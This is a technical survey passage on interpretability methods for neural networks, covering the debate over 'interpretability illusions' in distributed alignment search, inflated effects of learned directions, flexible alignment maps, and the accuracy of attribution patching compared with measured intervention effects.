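Researchers who had developed DAS disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the test for it can also reject good explanations. They apply it to the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), in the three-unit network. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. This is 20% of the direction's full effect, so the test classifies h₃ as an illusion even though that unit drives the output.

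That figure depends on the vector's length. The connected part has a length of about 0.45, and researchers normally rescale a direction to length 1 before patching along it. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect, giving an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. The connected part of the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in the network that Makelov and colleagues built to illustrate the problem. The test did show a large difference between the MLP and the running sum in GPT-2.

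The example is also weak because the roles of its three units depend on the choice of axes, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Rotating the hidden layer suitably makes the illusory direction the unit that carries the input, and makes other directions the disconnected and dormant units. Wu and colleagues interpret the network as copying its input in two equally real ways at once. According to Makelov and colleagues, a similar rotation in a language model would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the running sum, so the choice of axes is less arbitrary there.

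Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The direction in the MLP switched only 4.2% of the answers, which they would report as finding nothing. In their own run, DAS matched the hypothesis on about 4% of pairs in the MLP and 70% in the running sum. They add that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference but doesn't change the answer.

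GPT-2's logit difference on these sentences averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one component, because the circuit usually sends the same signal through several components, and three effects of this size would reverse the answer.

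In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change a single fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and tested each direction on the same pair of facts used to train it. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only make the model return the source's answer, and that it would probably not work for any other fact.

Both sides accept that patching these directions can change the output, but they disagree about what the change is evidence for. Makelov and colleagues want to know which features the model uses when it runs normally, so they exclude a pathway that stays inactive on every ordinary input. Wu and colleagues consider a network's response to unusual internal states part of how it works too, and for them a well-supported case would be evidence of hidden causal structure. The first view is better for identifying which features the model uses,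 because a dormant unit contributes nothing to any ordinary output. The second is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model or find out what could go wrong inside it.

### Why a part can do more than the whole

In the table for GPT-2, the learned direction in the running sum, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, had a larger effect than the entire running sum (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and explains where the excess comes from.

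Let z be the logit for the source input's answer minus the logit for the base input's answer. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations at one place in the network, and let w be the gradient of z there. For small changes, moving the activation by a vector changes z by the dot product of w with that vector. Patching the whole state moves it by Δ, so the effect is w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves it by (d · Δ)d, so the effect is (w · d)(d · Δ). If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the space, then

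w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

To first order (ignoring the curvature of the network's response), the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative combined effect.

A two-dimensional example shows how that happens. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so patching the whole state raises z by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), raises z by 1.207, and patching only the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because patching it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same for both inputs. Patching the perpendicular direction as well would cancel that movement.

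If w is (0, 1) instead, the output ignores everything that differs between the inputs. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but the halfway direction still raises z by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, with Δ as the disconnected part and w as the dormant one. Inflated effects and dormant pathways can thus come from the same geometry at different angles. For a single pair with an angle θ of less than 90° between Δ and w, the largest effect that any direction can have, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

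½(1 + 1/cos θ).

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the corresponding angle at the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3. So changing the state along a single direction can usually have a much larger effect than changing the whole state.

### Changing only the training objective

Whether DAS finds such a direction depends on its training objective. The usual objective is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to the source input's answer. This loss keeps falling as that probability rises, even beyond the probability that the unpatched network gives when run on the source input.

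To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 14 language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They began at the last state before the output, where the correct reference is known exactly. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so replacing all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect, T. Starting from the same initial directions, they trained DAS once with cross-entropy and once with a squared error that penalises effects smaller or larger than T.

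With cross-entropy, the learned direction had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models. When only the objective was changed, from cross-entropy to squared error, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

A part's effect might also legitimately exceed the whole effect if the two inputs differ in two features that push the answer in opposite directions. A patch that changes only one of those features should then have a larger effect than a patch that changes both. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this for tasks on subject-verb agreement, where the original pairs changed the noun as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"). When they changed only the number, the median effects measured with cross-entropy were still 1.20 T to 2.14 T, much as before. The change of noun therefore doesn't explain the excess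 on these tasks.

The whole-state effect at a given place inside the network is usually smaller than T and has to be measured. The researchers compared it with the effect of the direction learned by cross-entropy DAS at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, and the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". At the verb in layer 10, patching the whole state produced an effect of 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction produced 0.86 T.

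Most of that excess came from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, the effect of the learned direction fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. The direction had apparently made later positions attend more to the verb than they would have on either input. Across all the places they tested, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

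The squared error did not prevent inflation inside the network when its target was T, because a single place normally produces only part of T. When the target was the whole-state effect of the same place, the learned effect was close to that effect.

These experiments show that the size of a learned effect depends partly on the objective chosen for training. They don't show that a direction trained to match the whole state is the right one, since many directions can have the same effect. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. Summed over most of the tasks, the difference in means between two classes gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect and the mean gradient gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

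The result changes how rankings of methods should be read. CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, had ranked DAS first, with a median score two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt its tests and attribute DAS's advantage to inflation. But the same comparison did not overturn other published findings, including the path that CausalGym traced through one model for words such as "ever", which need a "no" earlier in the sentence.

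### Maps flexible enough to fit almost anything

DAS assumes that the network represents features as straight directions, and it patches along them. Some features may have a more complicated form, so one might train a second neural network to transform the activations, then patch some of the transformed values and transform the result back. Researchers call such a transformation an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, one can match practically any network to any hypothesis about how the network solves its task.

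The two main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output. The theorem also requires that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network solves the task and is large enough to accommodate the steps of the hypothesis. A match then exists, roughly, because a sufficiently flexible map can perform the hypothesised computation itself, so the network only has to pass on the result. The map can recover the input from an activation and use it to compute any variable in the hypothesis. After the patch, it can select a state that leads to the predicted answer.

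This establishes only that such a map exists, and training might still be unable to find one in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train one on the sentences about two names, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, models with random weights matched the hypothesis on 100% of the patched runs, even though they could not do the task. A small network with random weights reached over 80% on a different task, deciding whether two pairs of items are both matching or both mismatched.

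An untrained network can get a perfect score with a flexible alignment map. By the standard that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps, such a score is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned.

Two of the results make this problem less serious. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the match broke down, so the map had memorised something about particular names. One hypothesis about the small network never scored above chance, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was still not flexible enough. The theorem allows more flexible maps than researchers can use in practice.

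Restricting the map to straight directions also helps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map's score rose during training along with the model's own ability to do the task, as expected of a method that detects what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards the linear map but say they cannot formally justify the preference. If a network represents a feature in a curved form, a linear map may miss it, and nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Linear maps can also produce effects the network does not, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same kind of excess with a single direction.

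### Checks for a learned intervention

Comparing a direction with random ones and testing it at different strengths are still worthwhile, but random directions are too weak a control for a direction optimized for its effect. A fairer control is to repeat the whole search on an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues did.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every intervention on a learned feature beside the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They also patch that place together with one other region of the sentence, in case the two work only in combination, and use the larger of the two patching effects for the comparison. This takes at most five runs per pair of inputs. If the learned feature's effect is larger than the patching effect, the excess is not extra evidence that the network uses the feature. If patching the whole state does nothing, an effect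 from the learned feature there shouldn't count as evidence of use. The comparison should use logits as well as the share of answers that change, because two patches can both switch every answer while one moves the logits much further.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state reveals the problem with the direction in GPT-2's MLP, where the whole layer gave −8% and the direction gave 46.7%. The comparison would not detect the illusory direction in the three-unit network, whose effect exactly equals that of the whole state. Because it only compares effect sizes, it cannot confirm that a direction is the right one. A whole-state effect near zero also doesn't prove that nothing in the state matters, because two features that the network uses may cancel each other out.

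Researchers can also check whether the patched activations resemble natural ones. Grant and colleagues turned this check into a training objective that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same values of the hypothesised variables. On a small artificial task, the objective reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while the patched network still gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. The directions also worked better on a part of the task left out of the search. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a little of this objective to ordinary DAS brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues warn that even a small departure from natural states can open a hidden pathway, so the objective reduces this risk but does not remove it.

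Finally, the test inputs should differ in both content and wording from those used to find the direction. Testing on new names revealed the problem with the flexible maps, and testing on new facts would probably have revealed the problem with the directions that Makelov and colleagues trained on a single pair. Held-out inputs are much less useful for detecting inflated effects, because a direction can push every input too far in the same way. On prompts held out from a benchmark of facts about cities and other entities, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could.

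## How well attribution scores predict the effects of interventions

Testing a feature by intervention takes many runs of the network, and a single sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features. Researchers can compute attribution scores for all of them in only a few passes through the network. If the scores reliably predicted what an intervention would do, researchers could skip most of the experiments.

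### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of activation patching. Let M be the output being measured, such as a logit difference, let a be an activation on the first input, and let a′ be its value on the second. Activation patching measures

M(a′) − M(a).

If M changed at a constant rate between the two values, this effect would equal the rate times the change in the activation. Attribution patching makes that assumption and estimates the effect as

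∇M(a) · (a′ − a),

which is the gradient at the current activation times the planned change. For zero ablation, a′ is 0, so the estimated drop in M is the gradient times the activation. This is gradient times input, applied inside the network.

One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts. Activation patching would take another pass for each neuron, which adds 14,336 passes for a layer with 14,336 neurons.

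The estimate is wrong when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose the output is M = a² and the patch raises the activation a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and the change in a is 2, so the estimate is their product, 4. The next term in the Taylor expansion, half the second derivative times the square of the change, is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which makes up the difference.

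The gradient halfway between the two values also gives the right answer here, since at a = 2 it is 4, and 4 · 2 = 8. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that in language models, midpoint gradients gave better estimates than starting-point gradients in most of the places they tested. But computing a component's midpoint gradient requires running the network with that component set halfway between its two values, so each estimate needs its own intervention.

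### Features that interact

Integrated gradients doesn't assume a constant rate, because it averages the slope along a path from the baseline. If only one feature h moves along that path, the score equals the effect of zero ablation exactly:

h · ∫₀¹ y′(αh) dα = y(h) − y(0).

Researchers usually score many features at once by moving them all from the baseline together. If the features interact, the scores can differ from the ablation effects. For example, if y = h₁ · h₂ and both units are at 1, each unit gets a score of 0.5, as in the earlier network that needed both of its inputs. But setting either unit to 0 removes the entire output, so each ablation has an effect of 1. The ablation effects add up to twice the output because each includes all of the joint contribution, which the scores split between the units.

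The table compares the estimates for h₁ in this network and in two earlier examples of saturation and redundancy.

| Output and current values | Drop when h₁ is set to 0 | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, moving h₁ alone | Integrated gradients, moving all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ · h₂, both at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| min(1, h₁ + h₂), both at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| min(1, h₁), at 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

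Attribution patching's estimate of the ablation effect in the last row is wrong. The halves in the last column are correct shares of the output, but they don't measure the effect of removing one unit.

Moving each feature alone would solve the problem, but every feature would need its own series of runs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that ten steps per attention head in an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task.

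### Predicting the same patch

The fairest test of attribution patching compares each estimated effect with the measured effect of the same patch. Zhang and Wang did this for 14 combinations of model and task. They calculated the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The average error was 7% for the best combination and 69% for the worst.

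Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched unit's own activation function, and the two were almost unrelated. Attention is one likely source of this curvature. Suppose the attention weight from one word to an earlier word is 0.1%, and a patch raises the underlying attention score by 6.9. This multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so the weight rises to about 50%. A linear estimate uses the slope at the starting point, about 0.001, and so predicts a rise of only 0.7 percentage points. Tanyel and Ayvaz credit Kramár and colleagues with noticing that attribution patching misses effects of this kind.

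Adding the second-order term takes roughly one more backward pass for each component, and it often helps. For GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, the second-order term overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%.

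The corrections helped much less on prompts that ask for a fact. Five steps left an error of 64% in Pythia-410M and 41% in Gemma-2-2B, and integrated gradients with ten steps per head left almost exactly the same errors. Both methods approximate an integral that should equal the measured effect when only one head changes, yet they agreed on a different value. This suggests that curvature isn't the main source of error on these prompts, and that the estimates and the measurements may have been for slightly different changes.

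For screening, ranking components correctly matters more than estimating their effect sizes accurately. Zhang and Wang compared the rankings of attention heads using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. τ ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, which means attribution patching ordered between about 68% and 86% of pairs correctly. The highest value came from Gemma-2-2B's factual prompts, where the error in effect size was 52%.

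*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found a similar contrast for connections between components. Attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. The method was still better at recovering circuits that researchers had already mapped than an automated search that tests connections by intervening on them.

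Attribution patching can rank most heads well and still miss an important one. In GPT-2, its top 20 heads included 19 of the 20 with the largest measured effects on the sentences about Mary and John. The head it missed, in layer 4, had the 7th largest measured effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

### Scores that explain something else

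Some studies report much weaker agreement, but they compared interventions with scores that did not estimate those interventions' effects. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed decomposed GPT-2 small's activations on sentences from film reviews into sparse-autoencoder features. They trained probes to predict from these features whether a sentence was positive, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's importance to the probes. To measure causal effects, they increased each of 116 features at the last word and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

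When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were at most 0.28, and none of them reliably predicted the direction. Agreement among several attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the language model.

However, the scores explained the probe, while the effects were changes in GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because people use such features to explain the language model. But a score could describe the probe perfectly and still fail to predict the effect on GPT-2, since the probe may rely on a feature that GPT-2 ignores. The experiment is good evidence against using explanations of a probe to predict the effects of interventions on a model. It is only weak evidence about attribution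 patching, which would use the gradient of GPT-2's logits.

Averaging may explain part of the failure to predict direction. For a linear probe with weight wⱼ on feature j, all three methods reduce to

wⱼ · (average activation on the scored sentences − average activation on the baseline sentences).

Both groups of sentences were random samples from the same collection, so the difference is small and its sign is largely a matter of chance. The intervention always raised the feature, so the natural way to predict the direction of the effect is from the sign of wⱼ alone. The raw weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects, compared with −0.05 for the averaged scores.

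Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared probes with gradients of the model's own output on four pairs of language model and sparse autoencoder. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. Probes predicted it correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Sets of features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or probe weights.

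This strongly supports using the model's own gradient, though predicting a sign is easier than predicting a size. The count also excludes ablations with no effect, so it misses cases where the gradient predicted an effect that never appeared. Probes seem to do worse in some settings than in others, since the linear probe's weights in GPT-2 small were somewhat informative about direction.

The results in *reward-lens* look even worse for attribution. In a reward model, the final score is a weighted sum of what each layer adds to the running total, so one can calculate each layer's direct contribution exactly. *reward-lens* ranked the 64 attention and MLP layers of two reward models by this contribution and by the effect of patching them. The mean rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

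These averages come from only three pairs of replies in each model, and the study compared direct effects with total effects, which also include a layer's effects through later layers. On one pair, the last MLP layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points of reward, but patching the first MLP layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. That is unsurprising, since every later layer depends on the first one and only the final score comes after the last. The two methods measure different things, so the mismatch doesn't mean that either is inaccurate. The study still shows that researchers can't use direct contributions, which take about 10 seconds per pair to compute, in place of patching, which took about 30 minutes.

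### Matching the score to the intervention

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement comes from a mismatch of this kind. It used flyvis, a network that estimates motion in films and is wired according to a map of the fruit fly's visual system. Flyvis has 604 types of connection between cell types, few enough that Dhawan could intervene on every one in ten trained versions of the network, for two behaviours.

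One intervention set a connection to zero, and another replaced its signal with the average signal from other films. Their effects can be very different when the signal varies little around a large average, because only the first removes that average. A score based on setting the connection to zero is then a poor estimate of the effect of replacing its signal, even if the gradient is perfectly accurate.

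| Score | Change the score assumes | Change in the experiment | Rank correlation for the two behaviours | Top 20 connections found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Set to zero | Set to zero | 0.90 and 0.89 | 50% |
| Attribution patching | Set to zero | Replace with average | 0.19 and 0.06 | 49% |
| Attribution patching | Replace with average | Replace with average | 0.88 and 0.86 | 66% |
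| Integrated gradients | Set to zero | Set to zero | 0.78 and 0.61 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | Replace with average | Replace with average | 0.57 and 0.39 | 51% |

Matching the score to the intervention raised attribution patching's average correlation from 0.13 to 0.87, so most of the disagreement came from the mismatch. Integrated gradients did worse than attribution patching even when matched, probably because it scaled all 604 connections together while the experiment changed one at a time. The same difference arises in the network that multiplies h₁ by h₂.

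The mismatch mattered less for finding important connections. Even the mismatched attribution-patching score ranked a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it 93% of the time. But the 20 connections ranked highest by the matched score included only about 13 of the true top 20, so a score can have a high correlation over all 604 connections and still make many mistakes near the top.

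Dhawan concludes that the discrepancy arises largely because the scores and the interventions measure different effects, not because the methods fail. That also fits the experiments with probes and reward models, where the scores weren't estimates of the measured effects. It doesn't explain everything, because Zhang and Wang found large errors even when they tried to predict the effect of the same patch they measured. How much the mismatch and the prediction errors each matter depends on the network. Attribution patching may work unusually well in flyvis, which has no attention layers.

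### Learning scores from interventions

Scores for single components are also not enough to choose a small set that works together, even when they are exact measurements of each component's effect. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked connections in flyvis, set the others to zero, and counted how many were needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on at least six of eight test films. The median was 320 out of 604 connections, whether they were ranked by their measured effects or by integrated gradients. Ranking by attribution patching required all 604.

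*Matryoshka attribution* trains the scores on interventions that change many components at once. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the program picks a random number k and a pair of inputs. It keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components at their ordinary activations and moves the rest towards their values on the second input. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the original answer. Because k varies during training, the final ranking is trained to work for sets of every size.

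After one training step, this method's scores are, on average, a version of integrated gradients, a gradient-based method. Further training can correct the scores where they fail to identify sets that preserve the answer.

The method leads a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, patches all the others, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains, averaged over sets of different sizes. A score of 1 would mean that the partial networks reproduce the original difference on average, so a score of 5.6 means that they favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole network does. Part of a state can also have a larger effect than the whole state, and in both cases the training objective rewards the excess.

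The paper acknowledges this flaw and adds a measure based only on whether the network still scores the right answer higher, with more weight on small sets. On that measure, the new method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was close behind for others. The new method's ranking seems useful for choosing sets, but its lead on the main benchmark exaggerates its advantage.

A high score from this method means that the component helps a small set of components preserve the answer. The score doesn't predict the effect of ablating that component alone. If two units can replace each other, keeping one is enough, so the objective doesn't require both to rank highly. The scores also no longer save much compute compared with interventions, because training them requires running many.

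### Screening first, then confirming

Researchers seldom need an accurate estimate for every component, because they can compute attribution scores for all of them and then measure the effects of those with the largest scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. They found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest measured effects in a layer by patching only the few hundred with the largest estimates, a few percent of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

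Accurate values for the whole layer can take many more measurements. Measuring 32 neurons reduced the total error to 1% of the total effect on a verb agreement task, but reaching that level took 2,416 neurons on the sentences about two names and 5,664 on factual prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also used some of their measurements on a sample of neurons spread across the whole range of estimates, then shifted every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. When they based the shift on the errors of the top-ranked neurons, accuracy got worse in eight of nine settings, because those errors were not typical of the other neurons.

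The same sampling problem arises when researchers intervene only on the top-ranked components. They can identify false positives among the high scores, but not important components that the ranking missed, such as the layer-4 head in GPT-2. Intervening on a random sample of low-ranked components helps estimate how common such misses are.

Researchers can also check for estimates that are likely to be wrong. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate and flag components where the ratio is above 0.3. The ratio was 1.32 for the missed head. In Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. That is acceptable for a screening test because ruling out a false alarm takes only one extra measurement.

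Corrections learned on one set of prompts are less dependable and need to be checked on new prompts. On factual prompts, Zhang and colleagues used a few measured prompts to correct each attention head's average estimate on new ones, which reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models. On the sentences about two names, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of those models.

A researcher should first decide which intervention the claim is about, then rank the features by a score that estimates that intervention's effect on the model's own output. The researcher should then measure the intervention's actual effect on new prompts for the highest-ranked features, those with unreliable estimates, and a random sample of the rest.

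Scoring features by attribution and then ablating them one at a time will miss some features that matter. When either of two units is enough to produce an output, attribution patching correctly predicts that ablating one alone will do nothing, so neither the score nor the ablation reveals that the output depends on the pair. Ablating both units together can reveal this dependence.
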